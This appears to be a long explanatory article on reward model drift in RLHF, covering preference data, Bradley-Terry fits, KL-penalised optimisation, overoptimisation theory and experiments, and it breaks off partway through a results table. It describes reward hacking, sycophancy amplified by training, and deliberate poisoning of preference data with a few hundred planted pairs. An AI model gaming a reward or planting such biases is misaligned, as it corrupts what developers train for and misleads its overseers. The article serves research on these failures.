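# Reward model drift: how small changes in preference data change what a language model is trained towards, and how early the change can be detected

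## Reward models, preference data and what drift means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is meant to be higher for better responses. Developers train it on preference data, which records which of two responses to a prompt a person, or sometimes another model, judged better. They then train a language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It requires far more judgements than people could supply, so the reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and provides the rest.

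"Reward model drift" has no settled definition. Broadly, it means any change, between experiments or over time, in how well a reward model's scores match its developers' intended objective. The change may start small, with a different group of labellers or a language model that starts writing in an unfamiliar way. But because training keeps pushing the language model towards whatever scores highest, the size of the initial change does not reliably predict the size of the final effect.

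### From comparisons to a trained model

Nathan Lambert's online textbook, *The RLHF Book*, treats OpenAI's InstructGPT as the canonical recipe for RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they built it. They began with GPT-3, a model that continues text, and fine-tuned it on example answers from contractors. They then collected four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, mostly from this fine-tuned model. One of about 40 labellers ranked the responses to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, which gave six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine.

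These judgements are noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with their hired labellers on only 38% of sentiment judgements and 46% of summaries, though they were picking the best of four samples, where guessing gives 25%. The same paper warns against having those labellers evaluate the finished model, because a good result would show that the model fits the labellers, quirks included, but not whether their choices capture what the researchers care about.

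Lambert's *Preference Data* describes how companies now buy comparisons, typically under a contract of about six weeks with weekly deliveries. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of later ones, while they and the vendor are still refining the instructions. Labellers often mark how strongly they prefer one response on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually keep only which response was preferred. The chosen response is only the better of the pair, and both may be wrong. Lambert also lists unintended biases in the data, such as favouring long answers, certain formatting, or agreement with the user. A preference dataset therefore combines different batches, labellers and instructions, and its make-up can change without anyone deciding to change the objective.

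The next step is to fit the reward model. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that labellers will choose A roughly three times in four. Fitting adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the labeller's choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B.

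The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, so a raw score means nothing by itself, and a reward model giving higher scores than another is not a sign of drift. Developers check a new reward model on comparisons they kept out of training. The training and held-out comparisons together are the reference data.

Then comes the optimisation. The language model in training is called the policy. It receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts and responses, is

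reward model's score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is the model that training started from, and is unrelated to the reference data. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. Each response contributes the natural logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. If a response is now 20 times as probable as it was at the start, that logarithm is about 3, and with β set to 0.1 the response loses 0.3 from its score.

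The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. It penalises distance whether the move was good or bad. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that a very small but well-targeted change could alter a policy's behaviour substantially while increasing KL only slightly.

Many current pipelines replace the trained reward model with a judge, a language model that scores outputs using written criteria. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

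Both variants still rely on a stand-in. In DPO, β times the logarithm of the probability ratio just described replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the comparisons still determine what counts as good. Model judges are attractive because they are cheap. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at one to ten dollars or more per prompt, and a model's at under a cent. He also repeats a rule of thumb from early debates that human data has high noise and low bias, while model-made data has low noise and high bias. If that is right, a judge's errors are harder to average away, because they all point in the same direction. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five judges on medical and scientific questions, each scoring responses against a written rubric during training, and found that changing the judge alone substantially shifted the quality of the resulting policy.

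### Three kinds of drift

Imagine a school that trains an automatic essay marker on pairs of essays its teachers have compared.

- **Data change.** A new teacher who likes long essays supplies some of the comparisons, and the next version of the marker gives more credit for length. The school's aims are the same as before, and so are the pupils' essays.
- **Policy shift.** The pupils work out what earns marks and start writing essays unlike any the teachers compared. The marker itself has not changed, but its scores for these essays are largely guesswork.
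- **Preference change.** The school decides that it now wants short, plain arguments. The marker goes on rewarding last year's style.

The published term "reward drift" belongs with data change. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, write the score that a reward model learns as a sum:

r(x, y) = r\*(x, y) + r̃(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r\* a shared reward that reflects what people generally value, and r̃ the drift that comes from training on a limited and slanted dataset. With several datasets, the drift term becomes a weighted sum with one term per dataset. If developers simply pool the data, each weight is that dataset's share of the comparisons, so 90,000 comparisons from one source and 10,000 from another give weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Difficult examples also have more influence during training, so a dataset's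 effect doesn't depend only on its size. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses, but the formula cannot separate the shared part of that gap from the drift. Both grow, and the reward model gives extreme scores, which Zeng and colleagues call over-rewarding.

To see the effect, they trained copies of a small language model, Pythia-1.4B, as reward models on different public preference datasets. When the copies scored the same responses, the one trained on harmlessness comparisons shifted its scores one way, and those trained on helpfulness, web questions, chat and summaries shifted theirs another way. This is good evidence that the source of the comparisons affects a reward model's scores. The equation is more a definition than a measurement, though, because nobody can observe r\*. It also doesn't involve time, although the word "drift" suggests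 change over time.

Switching between datasets built for different tasks is a large change in preference data. Ouyang and colleagues tested a smaller change, in who did the labelling. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. Accuracy was therefore about three percentage points lower for new labellers from the same pool, working to the same instructions. These figures don't measure how that difference would affect a policy trained on the scores.

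"Overoptimisation" corresponds only loosely to policy shift. It describes a result, in which the policy's score keeps rising while the real quality of its responses falls, and policy shift is a leading explanation for it. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue for this explanation in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model learns from responses that the starting model wrote. Since it cannot represent human judgement exactly, its best fit is a compromise that favours accuracy on those responses. Once the policy writes different kinds of responses, a different compromise would be better, and more data from the starting model will not produce it. Even with unlimited data of this kind, the policy may fall short of the best one available.

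But a flaw in the data can produce the same pattern. If the comparisons favour length by mistake, the policy will write longer answers and get higher scores for them. Reward hacking is the general name for earning a high score through behaviour that does not serve the objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists overoptimisation among the term's near-synonyms, along with "reward gaming" and "specification gaming". DPO is open to the problem too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports overoptimisation in methods of this type, which have no separate reward model to exploit.

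Unfamiliar responses do not always make a reward model less reliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, with a frozen judge that had been calibrated on answers from four other models. It compared the judge's scores with an answer key on 25,600 of the policy's responses per run. The judge's average score never rose above the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat throughout. The questions had definite answers, which probably helped.

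"Preference drift" is a change in people's preferences over time. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) makes the reward depend on time, so the same response can deserve a different score this year from last. It lists new information, a change in who is answering, and social influence as causes of drift. A method that ignores dates treats outdated preferences as random labelling errors and gives them full weight. The paper instead discounts old comparisons by a constant factor for each step back in time. With a factor of 0.95, a comparison 14 steps older than the newest counts about half as much. The experiments simulate drift, for example by switching reward models partway through the labelling, so they test the method but don't measure how fast real preferences change.

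*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers the possibility that the AI system itself changes people's preferences. A training method that assumes fixed preferences can then reward the system for changing them. The paper compares eight ways of defining the right target under these conditions. Each either permits influence that users would not want or is too cautious to be of much use.

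### Measuring against a gold reward

All three kinds of drift are departures from an intended objective, but that objective is not written down anywhere, and it is unclear whose it is. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes labellers who extend the designers' judgement, labellers who supply evidence about some fact, and labellers who have authority to decide on behalf of the public. If labellers split 60 to 40 over a response, the designers can treat the split as noise when the labellers' role is to extend the designers' judgement. When their role is to decide for the public, the split may be what the designers set out to learn. The same shift in the labels could therefore count as drift in one project and as a correct update in another.

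Experimenters usually avoid this problem by choosing an objective they can compute. They treat the scores of one reward model, usually a large one, as the true reward, called the gold reward. The gold model labels pairs of responses, a second reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains on the second model's score, called the proxy reward. Experimenters can measure both rewards at any point in training, and overoptimisation shows up as a proxy reward that rises while the gold reward falls.

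Gao and colleagues introduced the arrangement to avoid the cost of collecting human labels. Estimating people's preferences accurately takes many labels, especially when the effects are small and plotting a curve requires measurements at many points. They used the InstructGPT project's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model, had it label 100,000 pairs, and held back a tenth of them for testing. Their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the proxies are smaller than the gold model to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for the reward model to capture.

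The gold model is trained on human comparisons and has errors of its own, so a policy can raise the gold reward without producing responses that people like more. In the set-up of Gao and colleagues, the gold and proxy models also share the GPT-3 architecture, and an error common to both would not show up as a gap between the two reward curves. The response with the higher gold score always won the comparison, whereas human labellers disagree about a quarter of the time. A frozen gold model's preferences also stay fixed, so these experiments can't capture preference change unless the experimenters introduce it. Gold-reward experiments are therefore more trustworthy for comparing which of two set-ups drifts further than for estimating how much drift real users would notice.

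Any of these changes raises two questions. The first is whether a small change, such as a few per cent of altered comparisons or a modest move by the policy, shifts the policy's final behaviour by a similar amount or by far more. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows a regular curve as the policy moves away from its starting point, which suggests that some of this is predictable. The second is how early someone notices the change. Developers who catch a fault before training the policy need only fix the reward model, but some faults reach users. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o three days after release because the model flattered users excessively. Lambert says in *Lecture 9* that the update's training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics.

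## Theory: why a small change in the data can change the objective

A change in the preference data first changes the fitted scores, and optimisation against those scores then changes the policy. Both steps involve an exponential, so a change of a few percentage points can grow at either step. It can also stay small, and we can tell fairly precisely from the formulas when it will.

### Filling in the comparisons nobody made

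To see how a reward model fills in a missing comparison, take three responses to one prompt, A, B and C. Labellers have compared A with C and C with B, but never A with B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds that A beats C (the probability that it wins divided by the probability that it loses) equal exp(r(A) − r(C)). The odds that C beats B equal exp(r(C) − r(B)). Multiplying the two cancels r(C) and leaves the odds for the pair that nobody compared:

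odds(A beats B) = odds(A beats C) × odds(C beats B)

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, used this relation to study how much the inferred preference for an unseen pair changes when the preference for a seen pair changes slightly. In their example, labellers prefer A to C 99% of the time and C to B 2% of the time. The odds are 99 to 1 and 2 to 98, which multiply to about 2, so the inferred probability that A beats B is 0.67. Now suppose the fitted value for the first comparison is off by about one percentage point in either direction.

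| Fitted P(A beats C) | Odds of A over C | P(C beats B) | Inferred P(A beats B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 49 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 0.02 | 0.995 |

One reward model would rate A and B equally, and the other would put the probability that A is better close to 1. The paper prints this probability as 0.96, and later as 0.95, but its formula gives 0.995, so the printed values understate the effect.

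The cause is the way that probabilities map to scores. Moving a preference from 0.50 to 0.51 takes a change of 0.04 in the score difference. Moving it from 0.99 to 0.9999 takes a change of 4.6. Near certainty, then, two probabilities that look alike can stand for very different scores, and the whole of that difference carries over to the comparison of A with B. The rate at which the unseen preference changes with the seen one is

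P(A beats B) × P(B beats A) / (P(A beats C) × P(C beats A))

At the starting values this is 0.67 × 0.33 / (0.99 × 0.01), or about 22. The denominator shrinks towards zero as the seen preference approaches certainty, while the numerator stays large as long as A and B are fairly close.

C is a bad response that loses to nearly everything, and the ranking of A against B depends on how rarely each loses to C. In 100 comparisons each against C, A has lost once and B twice. One more loss for A would make the two equal. One fewer would leave A with no losses, and the best-fitting score gap would then be infinite unless the training procedure limits the scores.

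Most comparisons are less sensitive than this. If the two seen probabilities were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, Xu and Kankanhalli's formula implies that the unseen preference would move more than twice as fast as a given seen one in about 7% of cases, and more than ten times as fast in about 0.3%. Since labellers often disagree, many preferences are probably far from certain. Near-certain preferences seem more likely in safety data, where one response may be plainly unacceptable. Xu and Kankanhalli see a trade-off for developers, who can either represent strong preferences faithfully and accept the fragility, or weaken those preferences in the data. The first option may suit a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain.

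They also looked for the effect in a language model, using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on made-up preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The data fixed the preference within the first pair at 99%, varied the second from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and left the third pair out. Comparatively small changes in the data moved the trained model's preference on the missing pair from near 0 to near 1. However, some of the large swings fell outside the region where the formula predicts them, and they suspect the model's existing biases and difficulties in optimisation were the cause.

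Unlike the model in the three-response case, a neural reward model computes scores from the text with shared parameters, so comparisons of similar responses elsewhere in the dataset also help determine how A scores relative to B. Longer rankings reduce the sensitivity too, because the Plackett-Luce model, which assigns a probability to a whole ranking of three or more responses, has a smaller sensitive region than Bradley-Terry.

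### Duplicates and single votes

The make-up of a dataset can alter the learned reward even when every preference in it stays the same. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) borrow a test from voting theory, which requires that adding a near-duplicate of one option leave the outcome almost unchanged, because the duplicate adds almost no information. They prove that the standard method, a Bradley-Terry fit with a small penalty on large scores to keep them finite, fails this test.

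Their counterexample has three responses and three groups of labellers. Forty per cent prefer A to B to C, 30% prefer C to A to B, and 30% prefer B to C to A. Within a group, each response beats the one ranked just below it about 91% of the time. Overall, A beats B in 64% of comparisons, B beats C in 64%, and C beats A in 55%. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, so the fitted scores can only approximate the win rates. Procaccia and colleagues show that the fit ranks responses by their average win rate against everything in the pool, so the ranking can depend on which responses the pool contains.

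| Response | Summed win rates, one copy of C | Summed win rates, two copies of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| B | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| C | 1.41 | 1.91 |

With one copy of C, A ranks first. Adding a second copy gives A and B each another comparison with C, which B usually wins and A usually loses, so B moves into first place even though no labeller's preferences have changed.

The example works only if labellers disagree in a structured way. If they all shared one set of Bradley-Terry scores, enough comparisons would recover those scores whatever the mix of responses. But real populations do disagree, and language models write most of the responses labellers see, often in similar words. In a small demonstration, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play labellers who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the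 original set scored romance highest. After they added near-duplicates, it scored art highest. A corrected fit, which gives less weight to responses that resemble others, produced roughly the same scores on both sets. They built the case to show the problem and draw no conclusion about how often duplicates cause trouble in practice.

They also prove that the intended objective can differ while the comparisons stay identical. Suppose that everyone in one population values B above A by 0.69 points. In another, half the people value B above A by 6.9 points and the other half prefer A by 0.69. Both populations choose A exactly a third of the time, yet the average advantage of B is 0.69 in the first and about 3.1 in the second. If the developers' objective is the average, they cannot determine which population they have from any number of these comparisons, or detect a change from one to the other.

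Leaderboard data show directly how much a ranking can depend on a few votes. Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote between two language models' answers to a prompt, and a Bradley-Terry fit converts the votes into a ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searched such datasets for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, using an approximation to find candidates and then refitting the ranking without them to confirm the result. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed which model came first, and removing three changed which models were in the top five. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes (2.74%).

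The two Chatbot Arena votes were upsets in which one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such votes have a large influence on the fit, so the chess-player problem also occurs in real data. When the predicted chance of a win is 99%, a loss incurs a penalty of 4.6, compared with 0.01 for a win.

The leaderboard figures don't transfer directly to reward models, because a leaderboard fits one free score per language model, whereas a reward model computes a score for each response from its text. Huang and colleagues also searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, so removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. And if the top two models were nearly tied, a tiny change in score can be enough to swap them. A policy responds to the size of score differences, which the second step covers.

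### From scores to a policy

The training objective from the previous section has an exact solution. For a single prompt, write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y and π_ref(y) for the reference policy's probability. The quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where both sums run over all possible responses. Now define a particular policy,

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

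where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective and cancelling terms leaves

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it equals zero only when π and π\* are the same. So the best policy is π\*, which gives each response its reference probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

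Since Z is the same for every response, the odds between two kinds of response change by a factor of exp(extra reward/β). Suppose that 5% of the reference policy's outputs have some feature, such as a closing compliment to the user, and that the feature adds 0.3 to the reward, other things equal. With β at 0.1, the initial odds of 5 to 95 are multiplied by exp(3), or about 20, which brings the feature to about 51% of outputs. With β at 0.05, they are multiplied by exp(6), or about 403, and the feature reaches about 95%.

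| Extra reward | Same advantage as a label split | Share of outputs at β = 0.1 | Share of outputs at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 to 50 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.03 | 50.7 to 49.3 | 7% | 9% |
| 0.12 | 53 to 47 | 15% | 37% |
| 0.3 | 57 to 43 | 51% | 95% |

The second column gives the split among labellers, on otherwise equal pairs, that would produce such a reward. At β = 0.05, a mild preference of 57 to 43 is enough to make the feature appear in nearly all outputs. The KL divergence is a weak warning sign of this change. If nothing else about the outputs changes, it rises by only 0.9 nats when the feature's frequency goes from 5% to 51%, and by 2.7 nats when it goes from 5% to 95%.

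Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, follow one possible cause through both steps. They suppose that a fifth of the labels come from people working under strain, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the more emotionally validating response. The recorded preference then moves from 0.50 to 0.53 (the third row of the table). These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured such an effect in preference labelling. Still, their argument shows why more labels won't always help. A bias shared by many labellers stays the same size as the dataset grows, and the reward model learns it.

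The same formula shows that a change in ranking, as in the leaderboard result, can have little effect on the optimum. If two nearly tied responses swap places because a score moved by 0.001, their odds change by only 1% at β = 0.1. The scale of the scores matters more, because doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. The extreme scores that Zeng and colleagues call over-rewarding therefore act like a weaker penalty, and a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing how widely the reward model's scores are spread.

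Responses that differ in one feature usually differ in others too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, in general, a behaviour becomes more common at the optimum when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among responses that show it than among those that don't. Here r is the reward and β is the penalty weight. The paper uses β for the inverse of that weight, so its formulas contain exp(βr). When the penalty is strong, the rule reduces to comparing average rewards, but when it is weak, a few very high rewards can dominate the average of exp(r/β).

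Suppose that 99% of flattering responses score 0 and 1% score 1, while every other response scores 0.1. Flattery then has the lower average score, at 0.01. With β at 1, training reduces flattery from 5% of outputs to 4.6%. With β at 0.1, flattery rises to 81% of outputs, and nearly all of those flattering responses are ones that score 1. A developer who checked only the average scores, or ran a first round of training with a high β, would conclude that the reward model discouraged flattery.

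Shapira and colleagues tested the simpler version of the rule, based on average rewards. They gave public reward models prompts containing a user's mistake, with 64 responses that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, agreement scored higher on average. They then sampled several responses from a language model and kept the highest-scoring one. Sampling more responses increased agreement with the mistake on prompts where agreement had the higher average, and reduced it where correction did. So the direction of the drift could be predicted from the scores alone. Its size is harder to predict, because the formula describes where optimisation ends if it runs to convergence with a flexible enough policy, and practical training may stop well short of that.

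### Low average error, high regret

The optimal policy depends exponentially on the reward, so good average accuracy on held-out comparisons is only a weak guarantee of low regret. Regret is how much worse the trained policy does on the true objective, including the KL penalty, than the best policy under the same penalty.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example simple enough to work by hand. The reference policy nearly always gives a good output, whose true reward is 0. With a small probability it gives a bad one, whose true reward is −1. The reward model scores the good output correctly but gives bad outputs a positive score. If bad outputs have a total probability of 0.1% and a score of 1, the reward model is wrong by 2 points on one in a thousand outputs and exactly right on the rest, so its mean squared error is 0.004. A random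 check of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of containing no bad output.

Optimising the policy with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(10), about 22,000, and raises the share of bad outputs from 0.1% to 96%. The average score rises from 0.001 to 0.96, while the average true reward falls from −0.001 to −0.96. The regret is about 1.6, most of it from the bad outputs and the rest from the KL penalty for producing them.

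Bad outputs become the majority once β falls below the reward model's mistaken margin divided by ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is their starting probability. In this example, the threshold is 1/6.9, or about 0.145. Making bad outputs ten times rarer cuts the mean squared error tenfold but lowers the threshold only to about 0.11, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of ε. A reward model can therefore have a tenth of the error on a held-out set and still be almost as dangerous to optimise.

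This result holds only if the bad outputs are possible under the reference policy, the reward model overrates them, and optimisation is strong enough to find them. A reward model whose errors are spread evenly, or that underrates unfamiliar outputs, won't fail this way. The flaw is in the reward model from the start and shows up as the policy shifts, so the reward model doesn't have to change during training for the failure to occur.

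### Heavy-tailed errors

In that model the mistaken margin is fixed, so a large enough β always prevents the takeover. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider errors with no such limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error, and the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential in x, and light-tailed otherwise.

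Their central theorem is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability of scoring above t to c/t, for a constant c, while keeping relative probabilities the same among outputs above t and among the rest. The outputs above t contribute at least c to the average reward, because each has a reward of at least t. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability has increased.

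If the chance that a reward exceeds t under the reference policy is 1/t³, a policy can raise its average reward by about 10 points by producing outputs that score above t with probability 10/t. When t is 1,000, it must produce them 1% of the time, up from one in a billion, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.15 nats. When t is a million, the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. The policy is then almost indistinguishable from the reference policy, except that it very rarely produces an output with an extremely high score. If the chance of exceeding t is exp(−t) instead, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats for any large t. The required probability still falls as 1/t, but the logarithm of its ratio to the reference probability now grows roughly in proportion to t, so their product stays near 10.

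If true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy can gain almost no utility, so the extra reward comes from error. The theorem holds even when error and utility are not independent, but it requires the reward to depend only on the finished text, as it does in ordinary RLHF.

Loosening the KL penalty makes the true utility of the optimal policy grow without bound if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit. This result depends on independence, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to fail in practice. They give a case where error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, but is large for mediocre responses and absent for very good and very bad ones. Selecting ever higher scores then picks out mediocre responses whose errors happen to raise their scores, and the gain in utility goes to zero.

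The theorem about heavy tails shows that harmful policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both reward and KL divergence, possibly with real gains in utility. They also looked at two open reward models. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, scores from the 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed. A search for adversarial text found nothing worth exploiting. Producing the best text it found 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and add about 0.02 reward. Samples of this size give little evidence about the extreme tail, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

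On this evidence, heavy tails are a poor explanation for the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues instead attribute it to dependence between error and utility, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than open ones. Capping the score removes the infinite case but not the finite one, as the bad outputs that scored only 1 show.

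### What a penalty or better coverage can guarantee

A strong enough KL penalty keeps bounded errors in the reward model from doing much harm to the policy. In the example with 0.1% bad outputs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts their final share from 96% to 13%, and raising it to 0.5 cuts it to 0.7%. But at β = 0.5, a better kind of answer that also starts at 0.1% and deserves its extra point of reward would reach only 0.7% too. Developers therefore have to give up some improvement for safety, and how much depends on the reward model's largest error, which they don't know.

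The other reply is to make the reward model accurate on more responses. *PoEM* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of reinforcement learning, points out that if the model's score is within ε of the true reward for every response, no policy's value can change by more than ε. The policy trained on those scores therefore has a regret of at most 2ε, at any β. But this bound requires accuracy on every response, and a test set gives only an average over the responses in it. *PoEM* notes that a rare exploit missing from the test set can dominate the outcome without affecting that average.

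Between the average and the worst case lies coverage: how well the reward model's training data represent the responses that the policy will eventually write. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that

gap between proxy and true reward ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the training distribution)

The factor C is the root mean square, over the training distribution, of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability in that distribution. If the policy's distribution matches the reward model's training distribution, C is 1. In the bad-output example, the square root of the error is only 0.063, but C is about 30, so the bound is 1.91. The actual gap is also 1.91.

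The bound holds only if C is finite, so the policy must never produce a response that had no chance of appearing in the training data. C depends on the probability ratio itself, while KL divergence depends on its logarithm, so C grows much faster when a rare response becomes common. In the example, the KL divergence is only 6.4 nats. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) therefore adds a chi-squared penalty, based on the same squared ratio as C, and proves guarantees that depend on coverage.

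Tang and colleagues also split C into a prompt part and a response part, and the KL penalty limits only the response part. Suppose that coding questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts and 20% of those in use. The prompt part is then about 2.2, so the permitted error more than doubles even if the policy stays at its starting point. A change in what users ask can therefore make a reward model less reliable even when the comparisons and the policy stay the same.

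More data help when they improve coverage. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that, under an assumption about how well the data cover the relevant features, the error bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so four times the data would halve it. Without coverage, more of the same data can be close to useless. Dandapanthula and colleagues show this in a version of their model with many distinct bad outputs, where each expert label corrects only the output it describes. If 100 bad outputs share the 0.1%, their theorem implies that even with 70,000 labels on ordinary outputs, the final policy would very probably still produce mostly bad outputs. About 1,500 labels would almost certainly fix the problem if the developers drew outputs from a distribution designed to cover the policies that training might produce. A real reward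 model generalises from its labels, so the difference should be smaller in practice. In the same paper's experiments on clinical notes and on a sycophancy task, labels chosen this way reduced reward hacking, but labels on the starting model's outputs did not.

Developers can't calculate any of these bounds directly. The error term compares scores with the true reward, which can't be determined from pairwise labels, and the coverage term depends on a policy that doesn't exist until after training.

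## Experiments that change the preference data, or only the random seed

Researchers measure the effect of a change in preference data by altering part of a dataset, training a new reward model on it, and comparing that model with one trained on the original. A few hundred comparisons that all favour the same feature can have a large effect, while random errors in a tenth of the labels often have a small one. Because training also involves chance, two reward models trained on the same data can disagree about as often as two trained on slightly different data.

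### Planting a preference for bold text

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, ran the clearest dose-response experiment. They started from 71,600 pairs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses from several language models. They deleted the pairs containing the format under study, then added a small number of pairs favouring it. To make a pair favouring bold text, they took a response containing bold, made a copy without it, and labelled the original as better. They trained reward models on these mixtures, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and tested each on 200 pairs that also differed only in format.

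The win rate is the share of those 200 pairs in which the formatted version gets the higher score. An unbiased reward model would have a win rate of about 50%.

| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Win rate for bold text | Win rate for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

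The 0.70% dose is between 200 and 500 pairs, depending on whether 71,600 is the count before or after the deletion, which the paper leaves unclear. It raised bold text's wins from 115 to 176 out of 200. The smallest dose added only seven wins for bold text, which could be chance, but it added 41 for lists.

These percentages understate the planted pairs' influence. The deletion had left no other comparisons involving the format, so the planted pairs were the only evidence about it, and all of them favored it. When a format never loses a comparison, nothing in the Bradley-Terry fit itself limits the score gap. A few hundred pairs would presumably have less effect in a dataset where bold text lost other comparisons.

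Ordinary data can produce a bias just as large. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model without deleting or planting any data, its win rates were 89.0% for bold text and 92.5% for lists, even though fewer than 2% of responses in the data contained bold text. The table shows the effect of deliberate poisoning, where planted pairs making up 0.70% of the data raised the win rate by about 30 percentage points for bold text and 26 for lists.

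A win rate counts the pairs in which one version scores higher, regardless of the margin. If a reward model scores every bold version above its plain twin, the win rate is 100% whether the difference is 0.01 or a full point. With β at 0.1, a difference of 0.01 would raise the odds of bold text at the optimum by about 10%, while a full point would multiply them by about 22,000. So the table shows how consistently the reward model favoured each format, but not how strongly a policy would respond.

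### What happened to the policies

Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained policies, comparing three methods. They started from a version of Llama 3 that rarely used bold text and used the reward model with both biases, whose training data contained 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote five responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and the policy trained on those pairs. Iterative DPO did this in three rounds, with new responses from the current policy each time. The third method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used for RLHF.

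| Policy | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
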